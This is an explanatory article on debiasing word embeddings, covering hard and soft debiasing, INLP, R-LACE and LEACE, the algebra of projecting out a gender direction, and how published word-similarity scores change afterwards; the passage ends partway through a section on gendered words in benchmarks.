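# The utility cost of debiasing word embeddings: what happens to similarity, tagging and sentiment scores

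## Word embeddings, the bias in them and the tests of their usefulness

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. The vector often has 300 entries, which a program learns from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. Words with related meanings end up with similar vectors, so software for search, translation or text classification can use the embeddings as a rough guide to meaning. The vectors also reflect what people habitually write about women and men, or about racial and religious groups. Gender, race and religion are protected attributes, which are traits that a system should not use or reveal. Debiasing means changing the vectors so that they carry less information, or fewer stereotypes, about such an attribute. Because the same numbers encode both the stereotype and the word's ordinary meaning, removing the stereotype may damage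 the meaning. The utility of the vectors is how well they still serve their ordinary purposes, and researchers measure it with benchmark scores.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

Embeddings build on an observation made by linguists in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but keeps seeing it near "garlic", "rice" and salty sauces, where "spinach" and "chard" also appear, will guess that it names a leafy green. Counting nearby words lets a program reach much the same result. In the simplest kind of embedding, each entry records how often one context word occurs within a few words of the target. For the context words "pie", "data" and "computer", the counts from Wikipedia are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5,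 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information".

To compare two such vectors, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it stops frequent words from looking similar to everything merely because their counts are large. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For cherry and information, the dot product is 40,716 and the lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018. For digital and information, it is 0.996.

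Practical embeddings are shorter and denser than these tables of counts. Word2vec, a method from 2013, trains a model to predict whether one word is likely to occur near another. Each time apricot appears near jam, training moves the two words' vectors closer together and moves apricot's vector away from those of a few randomly drawn words. The predictions serve only to train the vectors. GloVe, another common method, uses co-occurrence statistics for the whole corpus, and fastText also learns vectors for fragments of words. The resulting vectors have between 50 and 1,000 entries, none with a clear meaning of its own. Because no single entry represents gender, removing gender requires finding directions that combine many entries.

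All three methods produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. Contextual models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence, so "mouse" gets different vectors when it means the rodent and when it means the device. By 2026 such models have replaced static embeddings in most systems, but static embeddings are still used in teaching and in research on attribute removal. The August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) still has a chapter on embeddings before the one on transformers, the architecture behind contextual models. In June 2026 Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, ran their gender-removal experiments on word2vec, GloVe and fastText. Static embeddings suit such experiments because they are fixed tables, which researchers can alter and then measure exactly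 what changed.

### How stereotypes enter

Differences between vectors carry meaning too. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Jurafsky and Martin caution that the closest vector is usually one of the three input words, so programs exclude those. No single analogy should be given too much weight. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), the same arithmetic produced the analogy in the title, and also "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". The vectors came from word2vec trained on Google News articles, though one might have hoped that professional journalists' writing would contain little gender bias.

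The paper's better evidence comes from two measurements that used crowd workers in the United States, since a few striking analogies could be cherry-picked. For the first, the researchers subtracted the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* and placed occupation words along the resulting line. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the *she* end, while *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the *he* end, followed closely by *philosopher*, *captain* and *architect*. Ten workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their judgements agreed moderately with the positions on the line, with a Spearman correlation of 0.51, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly. GloVe vectors built from a web crawl ranked the occupations in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two embeddings, so the ordering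 was not peculiar to one news corpus.

The second measurement used a program to generate analogies from the pair she–he. The program searched for pairs of words x and y whose difference was as nearly parallel as possible to the difference between she and he, scoring each pair by the cosine of the two differences. To keep the two words close in meaning, it rejected pairs whose vectors lay more than 60 degrees apart. Ten workers judged whether each of the top 150 pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five of the ten saw a stereotype in 29 pairs (19%), including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. The workers judged 72 pairs, such as queen–king, to be gender-appropriate. Because the program selected the pairs most closely aligned with gender, the 19% is not an estimate of how much of the whole vocabulary is affected by stereotypes.

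A single pair of words gives a noisy direction because he, she, man and woman each have their own peculiarities of use (man is also an exclamation and a verb). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten such pairs and extracted the direction that accounts for most of the variation in their differences. Most of the methods in later sections start from this gender direction. Across 327 occupation words, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random directions in 300 dimensions. Gender is thus a small but consistent part of a typical occupation word's vector.

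Word embeddings can acquire stereotypes even though the training program only predicts neighbouring words. According to the 2016 paper, this happens through indirect evidence. Two words get similar vectors when they share neighbours, even if they seldom appear together. For example, "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what they find unusual, yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to the female words. Indirect evidence also produces bias between words that have no gender in their definition. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. Jurafsky and Martin also cite several studies in which gendered words were more strongly gendered in the embedding than in the statistics of the text behind it.

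Software that relies on these distances may reproduce their bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science doctoral students at a university, where two web pages differ only in the names John and Mary. If computing terms lie closer to male names than to female ones, a search engine that uses the embedding to rank pages will put John's page first.

### What a debiasing method promises

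"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" (2016) stated two goals that most later work has kept. The first is to reduce bias, so that a gender-neutral word such as "nurse" is equally far from "he" and "she", and neutral words no longer cluster by gender. The second is to "maintain embedding utility", which means that words on the same topic, such as fashion or football, should stay close together, and words such as "man" and "father" should keep the gender that is part of their definition. The paper's proposed method, hard debiasing, removes the gender direction only from neutral words.

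The line between definition and stereotype is partly a matter of judgement. The same paper acknowledges this with the example of "beard", which most people link with men although there are bearded women. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, want "beard" to stay close to male words and "bikini" to female ones because a recommendation system could use the information. They sort the vocabulary into feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical words, and aim to remove gender from the stereotypical words while preserving it in the feminine and masculine ones. They argue that the result can serve as a drop-in replacement for the original vectors. This is a demanding standard, because software built around the old embedding should run about as well on the new one, whatever its task.

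Some of the associations a debiasing method removes may be both stereotyped and statistically informative. Bolukbasi and colleagues grant that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" could "capture useful statistics" in particular applications, but they still recommend erring on the side of neutrality. A benchmark score could therefore fall after debiasing because the method unintentionally damaged how the embeddings represent meaning, or because it removed a stereotype that happened to help with the test.

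### Tests against human ratings of similarity

The cheapest test of utility needs no further training. Take a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, compute the cosine for each pair, and ask whether the two sets of numbers put the pairs in the same order. Spearman correlation measures this agreement. Rank the pairs by human rating and again by cosine, take the difference d between the two ranks of each pair, and compute

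ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. (This form assumes no ties.) The five pairs below have real human ratings from a dataset called SimLex-999; the cosines are invented for the illustration.

| Pair | Human rating | Rank | Cosine | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vanish, disappear | 9.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| belief, impression | 5.95 | 2 | 0.31 | 3 | 1 |
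| muscle, bone | 3.65 | 3 | 0.48 | 2 | 1 |
| modest, flexible | 0.98 | 4 | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| hole, agreement | 0.3 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If a debiasing method lowers every cosine by 0.1, the order of the pairs stays the same, and so does ρ. If it lowers only modest–flexible, from 0.22 to 0.02, the last two pairs change places and ρ falls to 0.8. With 999 pairs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking would change ρ by only about 0.00000001. A similarity score can therefore stay almost the same when many cosines change, as long as the order of the pairs hardly changes.

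WordSim-353, the older of two datasets that recur throughout this literature, consists of 353 English word pairs. According to *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002), 13 people rated the first 153 pairs and 16 rated the other 200. All had near-native English, and they scored relatedness from 0 (totally unrelated) to 10 (very closely related or identical). Relatedness is broader than similarity. Coffee and cup score 6.8, although a drink and a container have little in common. In the ratings file *WordSim353*, doctor and nurse have a mean of 6.125. Nurse is among the most female-leaning occupations in the Google News vectors, so removing gender will probably shift the cosine between doctor and nurse. Many other pairs, like dollar and yen (6.3125) or drink and car (0.3125), have no obvious tie to gender.

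Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015) created SimLex-999 because they were dissatisfied with this mixture of similarity and relatedness. They recruited 500 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them to rate only similarity, giving car and tyre as an example of words that are related but not similar. The dataset has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. The researchers took 900 of the 999 pairs from a free-association experiment, in which people write down the first word that a cue brings to mind, so that the list would include many pairs that are strongly associated but not very similar. Raters moved a slider from 0 to 6, and the researchers rescaled the published averages to run from 0 to 10. About 50 people rated each pair. After the researchers excluded 99 raters, mostly for poor agreement with the rest, every pair still had at least 36.

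When Hill and colleagues had 100 more people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions, which ask for similarity rather than association, the mean rating dropped from 5.91 to 4.07. That distinction matters for debiasing because a link like the one between receptionist and softball is pure association. Scores on the two tests may therefore change differently when a method weakens such links.

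Raters disagree with one another, which limits how high an embedding can reasonably be expected to score. Agreement is usually measured as the average Spearman correlation between pairs of raters, which is 0.61 for WordSim-353 and 0.67 for SimLex-999, ranging in the latter from 0.61 on nouns to 0.79 on adjectives. But an embedding is scored against the average of many raters, in which individual quirks partly cancel. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), a multilingual successor dataset of 1,888 pairs, therefore argues that the correlation between one rater and the average of all the others is a better upper bound. That correlation is 0.756 for WordSim-353 and 0.78 for SimLex-999.

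Embeddings had nearly reached that ceiling on WordSim-353 a decade ago. One model from 2012 scored 0.713, above the agreement between two individual raters. In experiments by Hill and colleagues, word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia scored 0.655 on WordSim-353 but only 0.414 on SimLex-999. Small changes in WordSim-353 scores warrant some caution, because the test has few word pairs and few raters, and leaves little room for improvement.

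### Tests on a downstream task

The other way to measure utility is to use the vectors in a program that labels text. A researcher trains the program on examples with known answers and scores it on examples it has not seen. The program may be a tagger, which marks each word's part of speech or picks out the names of people and places, or a classifier that decides whether a film review is favourable. Embeddings help because a classifier trained on reviews containing "wonderful" can make a fair guess about a review containing a word with a similar vector. Jurafsky and Martin call this kind of evaluation the most important one for vector models, though it also takes more work.

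For some tasks the score is plain accuracy, the share of correct labels. Accuracy misleads when the thing to find is rare. A tagger that never marks anything as a name will be right about most words in a newspaper and still be useless. The standard remedy is F1, which combines precision (the share of the tagger's marks that are correct) and recall (the share of the true names that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

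If a text contains 100 names and a tagger marks 80 items, of which 60 are names, its precision is 0.75 (60/80), its recall is 0.60 (60/100) and its F1 is about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a tagger cannot score well by marking everything.

A downstream score measures the vectors less directly than a similarity score does. The researcher usually trains a new tagger on the debiased embedding, and the tagger can learn to reach the same answer from other information if debiasing has removed what it would have used. A similarity score is the cosine between the altered vectors, so no training step can compensate for the change.

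## What removing a direction does to the similarities between words

Most debiasing methods rely on projection, which sets to zero the part of a vector along a chosen direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Simple algebra gives the effect on the cosine similarity between two words, so one can calculate which pairs' similarities will change, and roughly by how much, before running any benchmark. The methods differ in which directions they remove, how many they remove, and which words they exempt.

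### The cosine after a projection

Let g be a vector of length 1 along the gender direction, and let v and w be two word vectors, also of length 1. Write a for the dot product of v and g. This is the component of v along the gender direction, positive (say) for words on the female side and negative for words on the male side. Write b for the same component of w. Projection replaces v with v − ag and w with w − bg, and multiplying out the new dot product gives

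(v − ag) · (w − bg) = v · w − ab − ab + ab = v · w − ab

The vectors also get shorter. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths fall from 1 to 1 − a² and 1 − b². Dividing by the new lengths gives the new cosine:

new cosine = (old cosine − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

In the table below, 0.08 is the average size of the gender component that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured for occupation words. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

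| Kind of pair | Old cosine | a | b | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two typical occupation words | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.396 |
| Strongly gendered words on opposite sides | 0.60 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.905 |
| Strongly gendered words on the same side | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.524 |
| A strongly gendered word and a neutral one | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.436 |

Typical occupation words move too little to change a ranking of word pairs much. Words on opposite sides of the gender direction, such as "king" and "queen", become near-synonyms because gender was most of what separated them. Words on the same side lose the part of their similarity that came from gender. When only one word is gendered, the dot product stays the same, but the cosine rises because that word's vector becomes shorter.

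The 2016 paper uses the same calculation to measure how much of a similarity is due to gender, expressing the drop as a share of the original cosine. The share is 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", 35% for "waitress" and "softball", and 2% for "footballer" and "football". Removing one direction can therefore take away most of a particular association even though the average occupation word barely changes. But the percentages may make the change look larger than it is. Two words with a cosine of 0.13 and gender components of 0.3 each would also lose about two thirds of their similarity, yet their cosine would fall by less than 0.09.

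### Hard debiasing: most words lose their gender, pairs keep it

Projecting the gender direction out of the whole vocabulary would make the vectors for "man" and "woman" almost identical. Hard debiasing avoids this by treating some words differently from others, in three steps.

The first step finds the gender direction from the ten defining pairs, such as she and he. It uses principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much of the variation they account for. The method can keep several directions, but Bolukbasi and colleagues kept one. In the experiments of Kresin and colleagues, the leading direction accounted for about 48% of the variation among gender pairs, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. Removing only the leading direction brought the average gender component of neutral words close to zero. That is nearly true by definition, because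 the component is measured along the direction that was removed, and it does not show whether the other half of the variation matters.

The second step, *neutralize*, subtracts the gender component from every word that is not on a list of exceptions and rescales the result to length 1. To build the list, Bolukbasi and colleagues first identified 218 gender-specific words out of 26,377, mainly by looking for dictionary definitions that mention words such as "woman", "brother" or "wife". They then trained a linear classifier to extend the list to the full vocabulary of 3 million words. This produced 6,449 exceptions, so more than 99% of the words lose their gender component. The classifier's F1 was only 0.627 in cross-validation, so the extended list probably includes some words that should have been neutralized and omits others that should have been exempt.

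When a neutralized word is compared with an exempt one, only the neutralized word's vector changes. The new cosine is (old cosine − ab) / √(1 − a²), where a is the neutralized word's original component along the removed direction and b is the exempt word's component. Suppose "nurse" has a gender component of 0.25, "woman" 0.4 and "man" −0.4, and the cosine of "nurse" is 0.40 with "woman" and 0.20 with "man". After "nurse" is neutralized, both cosines are 0.31.

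They come out equal because the invented "man" and "woman" differ only in gender. Real pairs differ in other ways too. In the Google News vectors, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by more than the gender direction explains. The third step, *equalize*, deals with this. For each listed pair, the program averages the parts of the two vectors that lie outside the gender direction, and gives both words this average, ν. It then adds a gender component of the same size to each, with opposite signs:

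new vectors = ν ± √(1 − |ν|²) g

The square root gives both vectors a length of 1. After these steps, every neutral word is guaranteed to have the same cosine with both members of each equalized pair, so "babysit" is as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". The guarantee doesn't cover similarities between neutral words.

Equalizing mostly preserves the similarity between the two words in a pair. If their original components are a and b, it lowers their cosine by (a + b)²/2. The strongly gendered pair in the table, with components of 0.4 and −0.4, therefore stays at 0.60 instead of rising to 0.905. The cosine falls a little when the components are not equal and opposite. "Male" and "female", for instance, both lie on the female side in the Google News vectors. If their components were 0.1 and 0.3, their cosine would fall by 0.08.

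Equalizing also removes distinctions between words that are unrelated to gender. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb (to grandfather a regulation is to exempt existing cases from it), but "grandmother" has no such use. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that averaging the two vectors erases this difference, which a program that predicts text might need.

### Soft debiasing: a dial between the two goals

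For applications where such distinctions matter, the same paper offers soft debiasing. It replaces the three-way treatment of words with a single matrix T that multiplies every vector. The program chooses T to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

where the columns of W are all the word vectors, N holds the neutral ones, B is the gender direction, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the total change in dot products between all pairs of words. The second is the gender component left in the neutral words. The parameter λ sets the exchange rate between them, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2. This does not mean that bias reduction gets a fifth of the weight, since the first term adds up hundreds of millions of word pairs and the second only one entry per neutral word.

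Soft debiasing need not delete any direction. As a rough illustration, suppose that T halves every gender component. The cosine of the pair with components of 0.4 and −0.4 then rises from 0.60 to 0.818, about 70% of the way to the 0.905 that full removal would produce. Very large values of λ remove the gender component from neutral words completely. Unlike hard debiasing, soft debiasing does not exempt gendered words, because T acts on them too. A moderate λ gives the best compromise for that weighting but does not guarantee equal distances.

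### INLP: removing directions until a classifier fails

Both methods from 2016 start from pairs that a person has chosen. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, works as follows:

1. Label a set of words. The researchers took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he", the 7,500 furthest towards "she" and 7,500 neutral ones.
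2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
3. Remove from every vector the direction or directions that the classifier uses, which makes that classifier useless.
4. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

Each new classifier trains on vectors with no component along the directions already removed, so under mild conditions the direction it finds is perpendicular to all of them. The successive removals are therefore equivalent to a single projection. The cosine formula still holds if ab is replaced by the sum of the products over all removed directions, and a² and b² by the corresponding sums of squares.

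What the mathematics guarantees is that each classifier in the sequence stops working. Whether a fresh one would also fail depends on running enough rounds. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. (A nonlinear classifier could still do much better than chance.)

INLP projects all 150,000 words in the vocabulary, including words like "queen" and "father". Ravfogel and colleagues list the nearest neighbours of several first names before and after the projection. The closest words to "robert" were "richard", "william" and "james" before INLP, and the closest was "pattinson" afterwards. The neighbours of "sophia" changed from "anna", "lydia" and "julia" to "hagia", "antipolis" and "topkapi". Without their shared gender component, names move closer to the surnames and places that they appear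 beside. The nearest word to "himself" changed from "him" to "herself", as the formula predicts for words on opposite sides of the removed direction.

### How far INLP moves the other words

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the projection distorts the space. For a single removed direction it follows from Pythagoras' theorem:

new distance² = old distance² − (a − b)²

Distances therefore never grow, and they shrink by at most |a − b|, the difference between the two words' gender components. Two equally male-leaning words stay exactly as far apart as before. For the pair with components of 0.4 and −0.4, the distance falls from 0.894 to 0.4, a drop of 0.494 against a maximum of 0.8.

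The bound holds for distances, but word-similarity tests use cosines, which can change even when distances don't. Both words in the table's same-side pair have a component of 0.4, so removing the direction leaves the distance between them unchanged but lowers their cosine from 0.60 to 0.524. The bound also covers the removal of only one direction. Each further direction removed subtracts its own (a − b)² from the squared distance, so many small differences may add up.

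A simple estimate shows why the number of directions matters. If the squared length of each 300-dimensional vector were spread evenly over all directions, removing one direction would take away about 0.3% of it, and removing 35 would take away about 12%. The average cosine would hardly change, because dot products and squared lengths would shrink in proportion, but the cosines of individual pairs would rise or fall. For two unrelated words, the typical shift would be about 0.003 with one direction removed and 0.02 with 35. These figures are only rough guides to scale, because real vectors are not spread evenly and INLP does not choose its directions at random.

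The 2020 experiment may well have removed more than 35 directions. Its classifier had three classes, so it could use up to three directions per round. That would make up to 105 in total, or 35% of the squared length under the same assumption.

Ravfogel and colleagues printed the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words before and after INLP, and concluded that the projection had done no significant damage. Only 10 of the words kept the same three neighbours, but the lists don't show that the neighbourhoods got worse. Most of the replacements are sensible. "Couch", for example, lost "sitting" and "bed" and gained "couches" and "loveseat", which are arguably better matches.

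### Getting by with one direction

Later work suggests that INLP removes more than it needs to. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, traced the problem to its classifier, a support vector machine. The classifier's direction depends mostly on the words nearest the boundary between the classes, so removing it once leaves much of the gender information in place. Their alternative, Mean Projection, averages the vectors of male-leaning words and of female-leaning words, then removes the direction between the two averages. In their comparison, that single projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds, and it left word neighbourhoods more stable. When they added random projections after it, the overall effects on the embedding space matched those of INLP. Some of INLP's effect on similarities therefore seems to come from removing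 many directions, regardless of what those directions encode.

R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), described by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, removes k directions, with k fixed in advance. The program alternates between improving a linear predictor of gender and changing the projection to make that predictor worse. Because exact projections are hard to optimise, it works with matrices that may remove a direction only partially, and rounds the result to a true projection at the end. Like INLP, it applies that projection to every word.

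For linear regression, the contest has an exact solution, which removes a single direction, the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. INLP generally starts with a different direction, so it may need to remove more than one. Predicting gender labels is a classification problem, which has no exact solution, and the alternating updates are not guaranteed to converge. The researchers therefore train new classifiers repeatedly to test the projection, and keep the version that leaves them least accurate. On GloVe vectors, removing one direction this way brought the accuracy of linear classifiers to almost 50%, whereas INLP had not reached chance after removing 20.

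After R-LACE removed one direction, 12 of 15 randomly chosen words kept the same three nearest neighbours, compared with 10 of 40 words for INLP. The difference is marked, but the samples are small and contain different words.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, supplied the missing guarantee by proving that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. Mean Projection therefore also achieves perfect linear erasure on the data used to compute the averages. LEACE meets the same condition while minimizing the average squared distance between the old and new vectors. It uses an exact formula instead of repeated training. For a binary attribute, it removes one direction, and it applies the same transformation to every vector.

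LEACE moves points less by using an oblique projection, which slides them onto the remaining space at a slant rather than at right angles. The paper illustrates this with four points, (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), where the attribute is +1 for the first and third and −1 for the others. The second coordinate is always the first plus the attribute. An ordinary projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which moves the points by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which is the best guess at its value that doesn't use the attribute, and the average falls to 1. Because the projection is oblique, the cosine formula above does not strictly apply to LEACE, and some vectors may get longer.

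LEACE removes fewer dimensions than INLP, and the difference grows with the number of classes. To erase part of speech, which had 18 classes, from the contextual model BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17.

### What the algebra leaves open

Moving the vectors less does not necessarily preserve more information. In the four-point example, the ordinary projection produces (1, 0) where LEACE produces (1, 1), but both keep only the information in the first coordinate. A classifier trained afresh on either version therefore has the same information available. The difference affects software that keeps using the vectors without retraining, and tests that compare cosines directly.

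Geometry also cannot distinguish a stereotype from a legitimate similarity. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean strongly male in the embedding, but are similar because of their subject matter. The formula still subtracts ab from their dot product, as it does for "receptionist" and "softball". Only human ratings of the two words can show whether the lower cosine is an improvement. When "robert" moves from other first names to "pattinson", the change would probably hurt a program that groups first names and might help one that looks up actors.

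Several researchers have argued that erasure tends to remove other useful information along with its target. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a remedy, an oblique projection that removes the covariance between the vectors and the protected attribute but keeps their covariance with the labels of a chosen task. Computing the projection requires those labels, because the vectors alone do not determine which directions the task depends on.

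## Word-similarity scores before and after debiasing

Removing one direction hardly changes the cosines of most word pairs, so it should barely change a similarity score. Most published scores fit this expectation. But several methods raised the scores, which is harder to explain than the small losses. After 35 rounds of INLP, the SimLex-999 score rose by more than 0.1.

### The published scores

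The earliest figures come from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who tested hard and soft debiasing on the Google News word2vec vectors. They used WordSim-353 and RG, a set of 65 word pairs that Rubenstein and Goodenough published in 1965. Later papers mostly used GloVe and added SimLex-999 and several larger benchmarks.

Some of the methods in the table below do more than project out a direction. The gender-preserving method of Kaneko and Bollegala uses an autoencoder, a neural network that turns each vector into a code from which it can rebuild the original. Extra penalties push gender out of the codes of neutral and stereotypical words. Kaneko and Bollegala's *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2021) replaces the lists of gendered words with a dictionary and requires the code to also yield the meaning of the word's definition. Yang and Feng's *A Causal Inference Method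 for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) proposes half-sibling regression, which predicts an ordinary word's vector from those of 446 gendered words and subtracts the prediction. Ding, Yu and colleagues objected in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2021) that gendered words also carry other meaning. For example, "bride" and "bridegroom" both concern weddings. Their two DeSIP methods therefore represent gender by the differences within such pairs.

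| Method and year | Embedding | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 | RG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing, 2016 | word2vec, Google News | – | 0.545 → 0.541 | 0.623 → 0.624 |
| Soft debiasing, 2016 | word2vec, Google News | – | 0.545 → 0.542 | 0.623 → 0.624 |
| Hard debiasing, rerun in 2019 | GloVe, Wikipedia | 0.347 → 0.350 | 0.616 → 0.617 | 0.753 → 0.764 |
| Gender-preserving, 2019 | GloVe, Wikipedia | 0.347 → 0.339 | 0.616 → 0.597 | 0.753 → 0.754 |
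| Half-sibling regression, 2019 | GloVe, Wikipedia | 0.347 → 0.397 | 0.620 → 0.655 | 0.754 → 0.776 |
| P-DeSIP, 2021 | GloVe, Wikipedia | 0.347 → 0.377 | 0.620 → 0.686 | 0.754 → 0.779 |
| U-DeSIP, 2021 | GloVe, Wikipedia | 0.347 → 0.376 | 0.620 → 0.683 | 0.754 → 0.773 |
| Dictionary-based, 2021 | word2vec, Google News | 0.447 → 0.465 | 0.624 → 0.603 | 0.754 → 0.779 |
| Dictionary-based, 2021 | GloVe, web crawl | 0.395 → 0.451 | 0.606 → 0.689 | 0.681 → 0.741 |
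| Dictionary-based, 2021 | fastText | 0.442 → 0.473 | 0.644 → 0.670 | 0.750 → 0.796 |
| R-LACE, one direction, 2022 | GloVe | 0.399 → 0.392 | – | – |
| INLP, one round, 2022 | GloVe | 0.399 → 0.395 | – | – |
| INLP, 35 rounds, 2020 | GloVe | 0.373 → 0.489 | 0.695 → 0.799 (similarity part) | – |

All the scores are Spearman correlations except those in the two 2022 rows, which are Pearson correlations, calculated from the ratings and cosines themselves instead of their ranks.

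Scores are comparable only within a row. Three papers scored the Google News vectors on WordSim-353 before changing them. Bolukbasi and colleagues got 0.545, Kaneko and Bollegala got 0.624, and Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, got 0.683. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute their low figures to a reduced vocabulary. The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.14, about 35 times the 0.004 drop caused by hard debiasing.

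Ding and colleagues report the same scores as Yang and Feng, to the fourth decimal, for the original GloVe and the four older methods, so these scores don't count as an independent replication. In the 2021 dictionary paper, the row for a benchmark of rare words is identical to the RG row. This is probably a copying error, since the paper reports 0.754 on rare words for word2vec, while Mu and Viswanath got only 0.537 with the same vectors.

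The gender-preserving method lowered five of the six scores, though Kaneko and Bollegala call its results comparable to those of GloVe. The largest drops were 0.026 on rare words and 0.022 on MEN, a set of 3,000 word pairs. Yang and Feng scored the released vectors on eight benchmarks and found declines on seven.

Part of this loss comes from the autoencoder itself rather than from removing gender. Kaneko and Bollegala also trained the autoencoder without the gender penalties, and that alone lowered the score by 0.016 on rare words and 0.011 on MEN, about half or more of the total drop in each case. It explains only 0.003 of the 0.019 drop on WordSim-353 and none of the 0.008 drop on SimLex-999. This control is useful, and most of the other papers lack one. The full method did better on GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to confine gender to a few dimensions, where it raised five of the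 six scores. SimLex-999 rose from 0.370 to 0.384, for example, and only RG fell, from 0.741 to 0.722.

*Double-Hard Debias* has no row in the table. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the usefulness of their vectors with analogies and with concept categorisation, in which a program sorts words into groups such as animals and places. Their work is still relevant here because the method removes a direction linked to word frequency before it removes gender.

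### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a sample of word pairs, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. When two rankings are unrelated, the standard error of their Spearman correlation over n word pairs is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.03 for 999 pairs, 0.05 for 353 and 0.13 for 65. The error shrinks as the correlation grows, to about 0.04 for 353 pairs at a correlation of 0.6.

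These are errors for a single score. The scores before and after debiasing come from the same word pairs, so a sample that happens to be easy raises both, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If each score has standard error s, and r is the correlation between the two errors, then

standard error of the difference = s × √(2(1 − r))

If the scores before and after debiasing each have a standard error of 0.03, as on SimLex-999, the standard error of their difference is 0.042 if the errors are independent, 0.009 if their correlation r is 0.95, and 0.004 if r is 0.99. A method that barely changes the cosines will have an r close to 1, so even a small difference could be genuine. Readers can't calculate r from the published tables, because that requires the cosines of the individual word pairs.

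A paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference between the two embeddings' scores depends on the choice of word pairs. The researcher draws 999 pairs at random from the 999 in SimLex, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then scores both embeddings on this draw and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero after several thousand repetitions, the change is unlikely to be due to the choice of pairs.

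None of the debiasing papers reports a paired test or a bootstrap alongside its similarity scores. Kaneko and Bollegala tested for statistical significance in 2019, but only for their measurements of gender bias. They released their debiased vectors, so the missing tests would be easy to add.

Without such tests, the changes can only be judged roughly. The drop of 0.004 on WordSim-353 after hard debiasing is smaller than one standard error even if r is 0.99, and the drop of 0.007 with R-LACE is less than two standard errors under the same assumption. Neither drop is good evidence of a loss, though a loss is still possible. The gender-preserving method's drop of 0.022 on MEN is stronger evidence. With 3,000 pairs and a correlation above 0.7, one score has a standard error of about 0.01, and the standard error of the difference is below 0.005 if r is at least 0.9. The rise of 0.116 after 35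 rounds of INLP would be nearly three standard errors even if the errors were independent, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

### Few benchmark pairs contain a gendered word

A small change in score could also mean that the benchmark hardly tests what debiasing alters. Kaneko and Bollegala made it possible to estimate how many pairs involve gendered words. They noticed that existing benchmarks contain stereotyped examples. In MEN, people rated "sexy" as closer to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy". "Soldier" appears with masculine words in several benchmarks and with feminine words in none.

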